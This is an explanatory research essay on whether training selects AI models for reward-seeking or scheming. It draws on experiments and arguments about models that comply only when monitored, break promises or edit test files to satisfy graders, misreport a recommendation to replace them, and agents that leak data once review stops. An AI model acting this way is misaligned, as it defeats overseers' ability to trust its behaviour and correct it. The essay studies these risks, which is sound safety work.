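A tie matters more when one of the tied policies is to obey only under supervision. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) studied this case with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight language model. Before reinforcement learning, they gave the model a goal of helping as many people as possible over time and taught it how oversight works, without showing it examples of behaving differently when unwatched. The resulting model, which they call a benign schemer, might obey a rule it disagreed with so that its developers would keep it running and it could help more people later.

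In each of three environments, the model worked under a company policy that made it less helpful to the user. The reward depended on both the quality of the work and compliance with the policy. Every training episode was monitored, and the model could learn this from a file in its workspace. A model that always complied would therefore earn the same reward as one that complied only when monitored.

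The researchers measured the difference between the compliance rates with and without monitoring. They ran 20 steps of reinforcement learning with four random seeds per environment, and chose the version of the model at which monitored compliance stopped improving. A developer who could see only the reward might choose the same version. The table gives the averages in percentage points:

| What the company policy required | Difference before training | At the chosen version | At step 18 |
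|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the customer the expensive plan, whatever they need | 10 | 95 | 96 |
| Leave type errors in the code of non-paying users | 1 | 61 | 66 |
| Withhold answers on sensitive topics, or pass them to a weaker model | 18 | 43 | 10 |

(The step-18 figures come from smaller evaluations during the run.)

This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the equal-reward result. In the sales environment, the model initially complied in about 10% of monitored episodes and never in unmonitored ones. A language model judged the model's written reasoning and attributed 71% of the compliant episodes to benign scheming, so rewarding compliance mostly meant rewarding episodes with that reasoning. By the end of training, 92–100% of monitored episodes, depending on the run, contained strategic reasoning about oversight, up from 2–26% before training.

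However, the researchers contributed to this by wording the users' requests in each environment to make benign scheming as common as possible among the compliant episodes and unmonitored compliance rare. The starting shares in an ordinary training run could be very different. The researchers had also not yet checked the automatic judges of the model's reasoning against human labels.

A control model that had learned to read the oversight file but lacked the implanted goal mostly didn't develop the difference. It showed none in the coding and sensitive-topic environments. In sales, two of its four runs reached differences of 39 and 31 points, but the control mostly complied because the policy told it to. Its compliance in those runs seems to have started in monitored episodes and not yet spread to unmonitored ones. The control is good evidence that reinforcement learning alone didn't cause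 the effect, but it is less clear which part of the earlier training did, because the control received far less of it.

Attempts to reproduce the sales result on other models had mixed success. Three of four runs with Qwen3.8-27B reached a difference of at least 96 points. The researchers examined the model's reasoning in two runs, though, and in one of them it mostly complied out of respect for the policy. With Qwen3.5-397B, the difference fell from 31 points to 25. The Nemotron models didn't reproduce the effect, and some rarely read the file that described the monitoring.

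Reward doesn't easily explain the decline in the sensitive-topic environment. Compliance earned the same whether or not it depended on monitoring, yet by step 18 the model had begun to comply in unmonitored episodes too, and the difference was 6 points or less in three of the four runs. The simple softmax model predicts that the more common policy would keep gaining. But in a neural network, learning to withhold an answer in a monitored session can also change what the model does in an unmonitored one, because shared parameters affect its behavior in both. Always complying may also be easier to learn than checking for a monitor first. Twenty steps are too few to tell whether the difference would eventually disappear in the other environments.

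Geodesic suggests another reason training might favour honesty over scheming. A schemer has some chance of defecting during training, so scheming may lead to good behaviour less consistently than honesty does. Training that rewards good behaviour might then reinforce the honest motivation more, even if it started out much rarer. This would break the tie, because the two motivations would no longer produce the same behaviour in training.

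The learned behaviour carried over to similar situations. Every trained model complied more when monitored than when unmonitored in both environments it hadn't seen, by 42 to 92 points on average. The behaviour didn't carry over to an independent test in which an agent has to summarise a spreadsheet that recommends replacing the agent. The model misreported the recommendation in 13% of episodes before reinforcement learning and in roughly 5–11% afterwards. Training had strengthened a particular way of handling company policies, with no sign of a wider willingness to scheme.

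*Training Natural Schemers* shows that training on a reward that doesn't favour scheming can still make a model more inclined to scheme. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to remove scheming by rewarding good behaviour only where they can see it. The paper doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would produce the traits that led to this result.

### The same problem in older networks

Models with nearly equal test scores can behave very differently on other inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs in which the subject and object had swapped places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer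 visited the doctor. Some copies got every such pair wrong, while the best got 66.2% right.

The copies began from the same pretrained network. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) explains that they differed only in the random starting values of a small added output layer and in the random batching of the data. Some copies learned to use grammar, while others mostly compared which words appeared in the two sentences. Work it cites found that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, so moving from one solution to the other means passing through worse ones. Once a copy had settled on comparing words, small improvements might not have led it to grammar.

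*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treated this as a general problem in machine learning. Training is underspecified when several solutions score equally well but behave differently in use. If a grader gives a task-doer and a schemer the same reward, the AI's motivation is underspecified.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to the loss having many equally attractive minima, and suggest that a stronger inductive bias might reduce it. An inductive bias can be quite specific. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. As in the gold coin example, an agent that seeks red things and one that seeks crosses earn the same reward. In later tests with two objects, the agents' choices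 usually depended more on shape than on colour.

What an agent had learned earlier also mattered. Brown and Young trained 96 of their agents on one object and then on another, and found that the agents still valued features of the first object after the second stage. If the two objects shared a feature, training strengthened the value of that feature and the agent learned to care less about the new ones. Reversing the order of the stages could change the result considerably. These were small image-processing networks, so the preference for shape may not carry over to language models. The order of training is a more general concern, because developers also train language models in stages.

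### Why narrow training can have broad effects

Fine-tuning can similarly teach a language model either a narrow lesson or a broad one. If every training example contains risky financial advice, the model could fit the data by giving bad advice only about money, or by becoming harmful in general. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broadly harmful behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2025 experiment in which fine-tuning on insecure code made a model give misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored".

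The general solution may be easier to learn than the narrow one. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues that found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a less harmful solution themselves by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same or a lower training loss. The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and all the runs may have ended in the same minimum, so it doesn't show that training can't reach a narrow solution.

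The model's state before fine-tuning also had some influence. Zhang and colleagues used the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation across questions in how well it later behaved. Fine-tuning the same model on different data changed which questions got the worst answers, so the starting point was only part of the cause.

The effect may be less stable than these experiments suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced misalignment with narrow data and at first found that a handful of good examples removed it almost immediately. Much of this quick recovery came from a difference in response length. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) regards the reason for the broad effect as unresolved, and cites evidence that measured misalignment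 changes substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers. The experiments make it plausible that a general motivation is sometimes easier for networks to learn than a narrow one. Whether that motivation is harmful depends on the data, and a general habit of helping the user might have the same advantage.

### Inductive bias as a contributor or an extra criterion

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways that ease of learning could affect which motivations training selects. On the "contributors to reward" view, a property such as simplicity matters only if it helps the model earn more reward. For example, a schemer with a simple goal might store it in fewer parameters and use the spare ones to do its tasks better. On the "extra criteria" view, SGD favours simplicity in addition to reward, so it could select the simpler of two models that earn the same reward,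 or even a simpler model that earns slightly less.

Carlsmith's example of a possible extra criterion is double descent within a single training run. A network reaches zero errors on its training data while still making many errors on new data. With more training, its errors on new data fall again. Several solutions evidently fit the training data without errors, and continued training found a better one, perhaps because inductive bias had more time to take effect. The example isn't decisive, because a network that makes no errors can still lower its loss by becoming more confident in the right answers. The later solution might therefore have had a lower loss, which is what SGD was minimizing.

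Hubinger argued to Carlsmith that the two views are dual perspectives on one question, provided the constants are right. One can hold the inductive bias fixed and ask which model earns the most, or hold the loss fixed and ask which model the bias favours. The free energy formula from singular learning theory illustrates how this could work, because it adds loss and complexity in the same units. But nobody knows the right constants for a large language model. Carlsmith compares the situation to predicting which house someone will buy when they care intensely about price and also have other criteria that nobody understands, and says he would look at the price.

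When two motivations earn exactly the same reward, any contribution simplicity makes to reward has already been counted, so only chance or criteria other than reward can decide between them. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, a motivation's starting share is one of these criteria.

Slack also affects the two views differently. If a schemer's simpler goal helps only by earning slightly more reward, that gain has to be large enough to influence training, and slack can keep it from mattering. If training favours simple goals apart from any extra reward they earn, slack gives that preference more influence. Anyone relying on this second view needs evidence that real networks favour the kind of simplicity a schemer's goal would have, since the small reward advantage no longer supports the argument.

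## What slack costs the argument for reward-seeking

Nearly every grader makes mistakes, so a model that works out what its grader rewards should sometimes score higher than a model that just does the task. This scoring advantage makes it easier to argue that training selects for reward-seeking than for any other worrying motivation. The argument has an endpoint version and a marginal version, and slack weakens the endpoint version much more.

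### The best scorer and the next update

The endpoint version of the argument compares finished models. A model that correctly predicts what its grader checks, and acts on that prediction, can match the score of any equally capable model and beat one that ignores the checks. If training continued until only the best scorer remained, that model would fit its grader very closely.

Fitting a grader doesn't require thinking about it, though, since the test-passer or a patchwork of habits could get just as much reward. The reward-seeker does have an advantage over a patchwork when the grading changes. If developers replace the unit tests with a reward model halfway through a run, a reward-seeker can change its approach as soon as it notices, while a patchwork has to learn a new habit. Unlimited training removes this advantage, because it gives the patchwork all the time it needs. So the endpoint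 version is a decent argument that a model will exploit its grader's mistakes, but it gives little reason to think the model will do so by reasoning about the grader.

The marginal version of the argument is about the model as it is now. Some of its episodes contain thoughts about grading, such as a guess that the hidden tests will try an empty input. If those episodes get more reward on average than the others, the next updates will make such thoughts more common. This happens quite directly in a reasoning model, because training acts on the written reasoning as well as the final answer. If the guess leads to higher reward, the update makes both the guess and the code more likely.

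This version requires only that the thoughts already occur and raise reward now, but it doesn't show how far the process will go.

### Turner's case against reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reinforcement learning usually won't make reward the main thing an agent wants. He is arguing against the idea that training will produce a reward optimizer, his term for an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Unlike a reward-seeker, a reward optimizer doesn't need an internal representation of reward.

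He argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Suppose you eat pizza with your friends and enjoy it. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led you to take the bite, perhaps that the shop is nearby or that the evening will be fun. It can't strengthen a thought about your brain's reward circuitry if you never had one.

Turner then imagines a human who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever helped the AI recognise the trash and pick it up. Later the AI works out what the button does. It still has no reason to seize the button, because no thought about getting the button pressed has ever been followed by reward. It even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would teach the AI to press it again, and then less trash would get put away. Most other goals would give an AI the same reason.

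Turner also answers the claim that training selects for reward. If an agent gets reward when it reaches a goal, and only then, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal. If the goal is the only red object around, it also selects for reaching red objects. Training therefore favours seeking reward no more than seeking anything else that always accompanies reward. This is correct as long as the grader is accurate. A faulty test favours some motivations over others, but it doesn't favour an agent that seeks reward over one that seeks to pass the test.

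The essay leaves more room for reward-seeking than its title suggests. Turner thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expects intelligent agents to have weaker, secondary values about it. If an agent already acts for the sake of reward, training will also strengthen that habit. He notes that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward in many contexts, whereas it reinforces the skills for each task only in that task's narrow context. He also says he had not yet tried to analyse agents that start out as pretrained language models. The last two caveats both apply to a modern coding assistant, which is a pretrained language model that developers train on a broad range of tasks.

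### Why exploration may not be much of an obstacle

If an AI might hit its reward button by accident, Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what pressing it would do. Developers can do that with a physical button but not with a faulty test, because the model has to take the test as part of its task. Critics of the essay therefore reply that little exploration is needed. Unless developers take extraordinary care with their graders, models will all the time earn the reward without doing the task or do the task without earning the reward, and a model that understands the world well can notice which has happened.

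Pretraining strengthens this reply, since the model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts. It may think about grading in only a small share of episodes, but that share isn't zero.

Critics also point out that language models start by tracking only which words tend to occur together, yet training gets them to use the meanings of words. So even if a model isn't yet thinking about something, training might get it to. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because meanings help with nearly every sentence and pretraining supplies the correct next token each time. An agent in a maze has to tell exits from walls, but it can solve every maze without representing where in the computer its reward is stored. A coding grader falls between these two cases. Predicting the hidden tests helps on many tasks, but so does understanding what the user wants, and on most of those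 tasks both lead to the same code.

A separate reply is that a learning algorithm with no goal of its own can produce a policy that pursues reward. In a task with two levers, only one of which gives a reward, a simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever because pulling it has been rewarded. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes its behavior. The same algorithm can also train a network that has a memory and receives its recent rewards as input. If the reward moves between the levers many times during training, this network learns to switch levers after a few failures, even when its weights are no longer being updated.

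The second network tracks reward because the payoffs kept changing during training and it could observe them, which made tracking them useful. A coding assistant usually gets no reward signal in the middle of an episode. But it often has access to test results or even a grading script, and what its graders check varies from task to task. Those conditions are enough to make reward-seeking possible, and Turner's argument doesn't rule it out. How often real training produces it has to be measured.

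### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The belief-changing experiments by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI are the best evidence so far. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler than training the model on invented documents, but a capable model may disbelieve a strange claim or treat it as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and users as a test and sided with the users.

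Changing a single belief gave misleading results. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. To block such inferences, the researchers gave two authorities opposite preferences in each set of documents. The documents state these preferences but never show an AI acting on them, so the model can't just imitate an example.

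Let $R_1$ be the rate of some behaviour when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it, and $R_2$ the rate when their preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$S = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. Using log-odds keeps the measure from levelling off when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues blame this on that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned toward the grader. They may well be right, but the result still makes a small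 positive score weak evidence of reward-seeking. Comparing snapshots of one model is safer, because any bias in the documents affects every snapshot.

They made that comparison on four snapshots of o3, taken during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning and before any safety training. For each snapshot they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style (such as whether to build a list with a compact expression or a loop), six pairs of authorities and both directions. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, whether the other authority was the users, the leadership or EU law. Pairs that left out the grader changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authorities in general. The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on a set of more realistic programming exercises.

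The results on honesty are more striking. In the promise-breaking task, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time under one belief and 9% under the other, which gives an $S$ of about 4.2. The early snapshot's rates were 40% and 24%, for an $S$ of 0.7. The late snapshot's rate before it had seen any of the documents was close to 87%, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an example, the late snapshot recalls that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. After reasoning that the grader runs unit tests, it makes the promise and breaks it. A second task, in which the model can succeed only by falsifying reports, also showed a small difference early and a large one late.

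Models trained to cheat on coding tests also became more responsive to the grader, even though the documents never mention such cheating. The size of the effect depended on the model. Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the test files. Afterwards, the average effect of beliefs about the grader on the choice between list expressions and loops rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. These figures cover one style choice on one evaluation, though most of the other comparisons changed in the same direction.

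### What the rise leaves open

The experiments don't reveal how much extra reward the o3 snapshots earned by following the grader. To see why, suppose that the grader's wishes decide a certain share of the episodes in the promise task, and that the model acts the same way under both beliefs in the rest. The share is then the difference between the two rates, which is 0.16 for the early snapshot and 0.78 for the late one. (If the leadership's wishes decide some episodes, the grader's share is larger by that amount.)

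In the softmax model with two motivations, going from 0.16 to 0.78 takes an accumulated gap of about 2.9 under the natural policy gradient and 7.1 under the ordinary one. With a learning rate of 0.1, these reward gaps would produce it:

| Updates between the snapshots | Gap needed, natural policy gradient | Gap needed, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

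An outside observer can't tell a large advantage over a short time from a small advantage over a long time. The promise task also may not have been part of training, so its share may differ from the share that training acted on.

A reward advantage may not have caused the rise at all. Later snapshots might be better at absorbing the documents, or they might recall them more often because they reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these and several other explanations, and found none that accounts for the change. But the model may still have come to think about graders because it understood its situation better, and these thoughts may have become more common without adding much reward. Developers could test this with a comparison run if they could design graders so that predicting them gave no advantage over doing the task. If sensitivity to the grader rose just as much in that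 run, extra reward would not explain the rise.

All the o3 snapshots come from a single run, and four points on a rising line don't show where it will level off. Later training can also change the trend. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a commenter noticed that the released version of o3 scored lower than the late snapshot, and suggested that safety training was the reason. According to a passage quoted there from OpenAI's earlier work, more capabilities training raised reasoning about the reward process again in models that had already had safety training, although the researchers had not studied this in depth.

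Failing to find reward-seeking in another model would also be only weak evidence, for now, that the model lacks it. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during complicated tasks.

### Thoughts about graders, written and unwritten

The marginal version requires that thoughts about grading occur, and a model's written reasoning can help show whether they do. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, warn that such thoughts can make a model's behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms that lie outside the story of the task. It reports that metagaming increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models, on games, capability tests and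 alignment tests.

On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and chose their final action to satisfy it in 39–42%. The second rate is higher, so a model can act on what it expects the grader to reward without writing about it. In one example, the user asks for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number. Rates in ordinary work could be much lower.

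Models don't write down all of these thoughts. Højmark's group cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

None of this shows that the thoughts amount to a motivation. Guessing what hidden tests will check is often a sensible way to work out what correct code has to do. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a post critical of the metagaming study, quotes the study's own statements that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that successful reward hacking stayed very low across all training environments over the same range. If the model hardly ever cheated successfully, cheating can't have supplied much of the reward that strengthened these thoughts. They may have increased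 reward legitimately, by helping the model notice a case it would otherwise have missed, or they may have had no effect on reward and spread along with some other habit, such as reasoning at greater length.

### Suppressing the grader representation

An experiment on Claude Fable 5 is more directly relevant to the reward gap. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, Anthropic reports that grader awareness increased during training, differed between groups of coding environments and was lower in settings that resembled deployment. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the work, the model also internally represents environments that are easier to hack differently from those that are harder to hack. Researchers can steer a network by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity while it runs, which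 makes whatever the pattern represents more or less influential. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

If the representation influences a share $p$ of episodes, and those episodes would earn $\Delta$ less without it, suppressing it lowers the average reward by $p\Delta$. If $p$ is 0.3, for instance, a drop of 0.003 would imply that $\Delta$ is 0.01. Højmark's group doesn't give the size of the drop, so we can't calculate $\Delta$ for Fable 5 this way. Still, the drop suggests that representing the grader was earning this model some reward, which is the premise of the marginal version that the belief experiments couldn't test.

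However, steering can also disturb abilities unrelated to the grader, so the drop in reward is stronger evidence if steering equally hard in an unrelated direction doesn't cause a similar drop. Anthropic found that steering against grader awareness affected how the model communicated in coding environments. If the grader also scored the model's messages, part of the lost reward could come from lower scores on those messages. The representation might also help the model do the task honestly, by keeping track of what the task requires.

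The rest of the model also developed alongside this representation. A model that had never thought about graders might have learned other ways to earn the same reward, so the drop is a poor guide to the difference between two finished models. This hardly matters for the marginal version, because the next update acts on the model as it is, with the dependencies it has built up.

### An argument that doesn't need the limit

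Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, reach a worrying conclusion without claiming that training finds the highest-scoring model. They compare a model that always obeys a rule with one that obeys only when it expects consequences. In their example of the second kind, an email agent ordered never to disclose private messages forwards none while someone reviews its traffic, but forwards a few to rescue a stalled negotiation once the review stops. If the two models behave identically in every episode used for training, evaluation or deployment decisions, no score computed from those episodes can distinguish them.

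This argument doesn't depend on the limit of infinite training, because the tie is exact after any number of updates. For the same reason, reducing the slack doesn't help. Disguising some scored episodes as unscored ones doesn't help either, because they are still scored and so only add to the situations in which the conditional model has to behave well.

Slack matters if the conditional model makes mistakes. Suppose that in one of every 1,000 scored episodes, it wrongly concludes that nobody is scoring it and loses one point of reward. It then earns an average of 0.001 less per scored episode than the model that always obeys. Training with very little slack would tend to remove the conditional model or teach it to recognise scored episodes better, while training with more slack would do neither. Baum and colleagues cite evidence that models are getting better at this kind of recognition,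 including a capabilities-only run that raised a model's awareness of being evaluated from 2% to over 20%.

They also claim that parameters that govern unscored behaviour receive no training signal. This is too strong for a neural network, where scored and unscored behaviour share parameters. That sharing may have spread compliance to unmonitored episodes in *Training Natural Schemers*.

Developers deploy a model, find some of its failures, train against those and repeat. Baum and colleagues argue that this selects for avoiding detection rather than obeying the rules, because the failures nobody catches remain. A few rounds are again enough, so the argument doesn't assume unlimited training. But it does depend on how the model generalises. If training against the detected leaks makes the email agent more careful with private messages everywhere, the undetected leaks will decline too.

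The "price" in the title comes from the idea that a trained model follows a rule only as long as doing so maximises its return. That assumes the model pursues return, which Turner denies. His trash-collecting AI would keep collecting trash after people stopped pressing the button. Baum and colleagues don't need the assumption, because they take no position on which of the two models training will produce. They still give a strong reason to doubt that good behaviour under observation proves much, but they don't predict that a model will seek reward.

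### How much each version loses

Slack greatly weakens the endpoint version of the argument, which predicts reward-seeking from the best possible score. Its defenders have to show that a real training run gets close to that score, and then that something other than the score favours thinking about the grader. The argument is still somewhat useful where honest work usually fails and cheating usually succeeds, but there it predicts cheating, which a model can learn without any general interest in reward.

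Slack weakens the marginal version of the argument much less, at least for models that already think about graders fairly often. If a model does so 5% of the time, the rate at which the monitor found signs of grader awareness in Opus 4.8's training, then an advantage of about 0.002 would be enough to stand out from the noise in a run the size of R1-Zero's, on tasks that the model passes about 70% of the time. If it thought about graders only one time in 1,000, the advantage would have to be 0.012.

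The training time required also becomes realistic. With a reward gap of 0.01, thoughts about grading would grow from 5% of episodes to half in about 290 units of time under the natural policy gradient and 1,240 under the ordinary one. For comparison, R1-Zero's run would last about 1,040 units at a learning rate of 0.1. If the starting share were one in 1,000, the ordinary gradient would take 50,600 units. Turner's objection is strongest when the starting share is tiny, which it probably no longer is for recent language models. But a model can think about grading without acting for the sake of reward, so reward-seeking could drive well under 5% of episodes.

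So we can reasonably expect models to think more about graders on tasks where doing so currently earns extra reward. The o3 results fit that expectation, and the steering result supports the premise behind it. For a model to pursue reward in every situation, the habit would also have to transfer to tasks where it earns no extra reward.

Slack can also protect a reward-seeker. Suppose reward-seeking already drives 78% of episodes when the developers repair all their graders, and the extra reasoning then lowers reward by 0.001 per episode. Even under the natural policy gradient, reward-seeking's share would take about 4,200 units to fall to 5%. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is 42,000 updates, four times as many as in R1-Zero's whole run. Repairing the graders before reward-seeking spreads would be much more effective than doing so afterwards.

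## What slack costs the argument for scheming

A schemer can exploit a faulty grader as a reward-seeker can, so it can match the reward-seeker's score but has no obvious way to beat it. It also has to work out why a good score would serve its other goals. The argument for scheming therefore needs support other than a higher score. In *Scheming AIs*, most of that support comes from the large number of goals that would give a model a reason to scheme.

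Before a model can scheme, it must have situational awareness, meaning that it understands it is in training and what training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the episode, which *Scheming AIs* defines as the period over which an action's consequences can affect the gradient. Finally, it must believe that scoring well now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs. Training puts no direct pressure on a model to care about what happens after the episode, because nothing that happens then can affect the gradient. If a run ends in July, for example, a goal about August must have some other source.

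### Long-term goals that arise by chance

Training might produce a long-term goal by accident. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. A model that wants coins in that time and one that wants coins over all time earn the same reward, as long as neither can trade coins now for more coins later. Once the model with the long-term goal understands its situation, it may realise that training will change its goal if it scores badly. It then has a reason to protect its goal by scoring well on any task, which *Scheming AIs* calls goal-guarding.

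This argument needs slack only if the long-term goal sometimes lowers reward, because otherwise reward gives training no way to remove the goal. In one example from *Scheming AIs*, a model has five minutes to solve a maths problem and uses them to write an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. Training would penalise that heavily, but a milder version of the goal, which distracts the model only now and then, could survive with enough slack. After the model becomes situationally aware, the goal may stop lowering reward altogether, since the model now has a reason to postpone acting on it.

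Developers can try to remove such goals before the model becomes situationally aware, by offering it more coins later in exchange for coins now and penalising it when it accepts. After that point, the model might turn down the trade just to protect its goal. Carlsmith warns that developers may not think of all the long-term goals they need to test for, and may not know when situational awareness begins. He adds that a pretrained model knows so much about AI training that they may have little time before it begins. This last problem looks bigger now than it did in 2023, because recent models already reason about their graders during training.

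Good performance may not keep the goal from changing, though. A model that schemes for gold coins and one that schemes for paperclips do the same things in training, so the reward doesn't depend on which goal a schemer has. The goal might therefore "float around" as other updates disturb it, an objection that *Scheming AIs* credits to Katja Grace. Reducing the slack wouldn't prevent this, because there is no difference in reward for training to select on. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to scheme, unless it was content for AIs with different goals to gain power.

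### The nearest goal with the maximum reward

Training might also create a long-term goal because the goal raises the model's score. Carlsmith's "nearest max-reward goal" argument is that turning a situationally aware model into a schemer may be the smallest change that lets it earn the maximum reward.

Much of this argument depends on which goal is nearest to the model's present one. Carlsmith compares the model's possible goals to restaurants. If there are ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest is probably Chinese, even if a typical Mexican restaurant is no further away than a typical Chinese one. Likewise, if far more goals lead to scheming than not, a goal that leads to scheming is probably close to the model's present goal. The argument is weaker if the Chinese restaurants are all in the same distant neighbourhood. Scheming goals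 might be like that, since any model with a short-term goal would first have to start caring about the long term.

Goals that don't lead to scheming may also be closer to what the model already wants. A model that learned to collect round gold things is already close to wanting gold coins, because training has been rewarding it for getting coins. If a model's motivation is a collection of habits, most of them probably concern its training task. Redirecting all of them toward power in the distant future, and adding the reasoning that connects power to the model's current score, could take much more work than correcting a few of them.

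Another difficulty is that every small step toward scheming may have to raise the reward. Carlsmith discusses an example of Hubinger's, in which training changes the goal "gold coins on the episode" to "gold coins over all time" by dropping the time limit. The gradient may not point toward that change, even though it is simple to describe in English. *Scheming AIs* argues by analogy that if a man mainly wants to spend time with his family, it's hard to imagine a tiny change to his synapses that would make him devote himself to the far future.

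Even if the steps exist, training has to care about the reward that the model is still missing. Suppose that a model's curiosity costs it 1 point of reward per 100, and that a schemer would lose 0.2 points to its extra reasoning. Becoming a schemer would then gain the model 0.8 points, while coming to want exactly what training rewards would gain it the full point. What happens next depends on the smallest gap that the run can act on:

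| Smallest gap the run can act on | Likely result |
|---|---|
| 2 points | The curious model survives |
| 0.5 points | Curiosity disappears, and either replacement can take over |
| 0.1 points | Curiosity disappears, and training favours the model that isn't scheming |

The argument for scheming is strongest in the middle row. With more slack, training can leave the curious model in place. With less slack, training can also select against the extra reasoning that scheming requires. Carlsmith says the argument works most naturally if training doesn't strongly favor one max-reward goal over another. He also considers whether training might first produce a schemer and then gradually turn it into a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker has less reasoning to do.

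### Counting goals

The counting argument compares the models training could produce, regardless of how training would reach them. Suppose again that training rewards gold coins. A model that scores well without scheming has to want coins, something closely connected with coins, or reward. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as its goal covers a long enough period. On the "strict" version of the argument, every individual model that scores well is equally likely, so training will probably produce a schemer because schemers outnumber the other models.

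*Scheming AIs* relies more on a "hazy" version of the counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still score well, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to expect something else. This argument doesn't turn the number of ways directly into a probability.

Both versions assume that schemers score about as well as other models, or that training has enough slack that the difference doesn't matter. In the restaurant example, the number of Chinese restaurants matters much less if Bob prefers Mexican food. *Scheming AIs* makes the same point about selection with invented numbers. If there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent ruled out half of the remaining goals, 100 extra steps could offset their greater number, and a large run has many more steps than that.

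That seems much too optimistic if a small reward gap is all that selects against schemers. With a gap of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, each update under the natural policy gradient changes the odds by a factor of 1.001 instead of 2. Overcoming odds of $2^{100}$ to 1 would take about 69,000 updates, nearly seven times as many as in R1-Zero's run. The ordinary gradient would take vastly longer, since a motivation that rare would effectively never appear in a batch.

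Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the counting argument for scheming relies on treating all of an AI's possible goals as equally likely, which is a poor model of how training works. They draw a parallel with overfitting, where a model fits its training data but fails on new data. Many more functions overfit than generalise well, so counting them would lead us to expect neural networks to overfit nearly all the time, yet they often generalise well.

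This is a strong objection to the strict version. (Their description of the counting argument is a little unfair, since it makes non-schemers benign by definition. *Scheming AIs* also counts reward-seekers and models with other unintended goals as non-schemers, and those can be dangerous too.)

The hazy version doesn't assume a uniform prior, but it has a similar problem. The same reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, because there are many ways to overfit. One reply is that overfitting was a reasonable worry at the time, since people had to work hard to find methods that avoid it, and nobody has found equally reliable methods for avoiding scheming. Developers can also detect overfitting by testing a network on new data, whereas a schemer tries to pass the tests.

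The reply is partly right, but good generalisation doesn't come only from clever methods. The experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that networks have a built-in preference for simple functions. Counting functions leaves that preference out, and counting goals could leave out similar ones. The agent that learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin learned an unintended goal, but that goal was closely connected with its training and didn't seem to be picked at random from a vast space.

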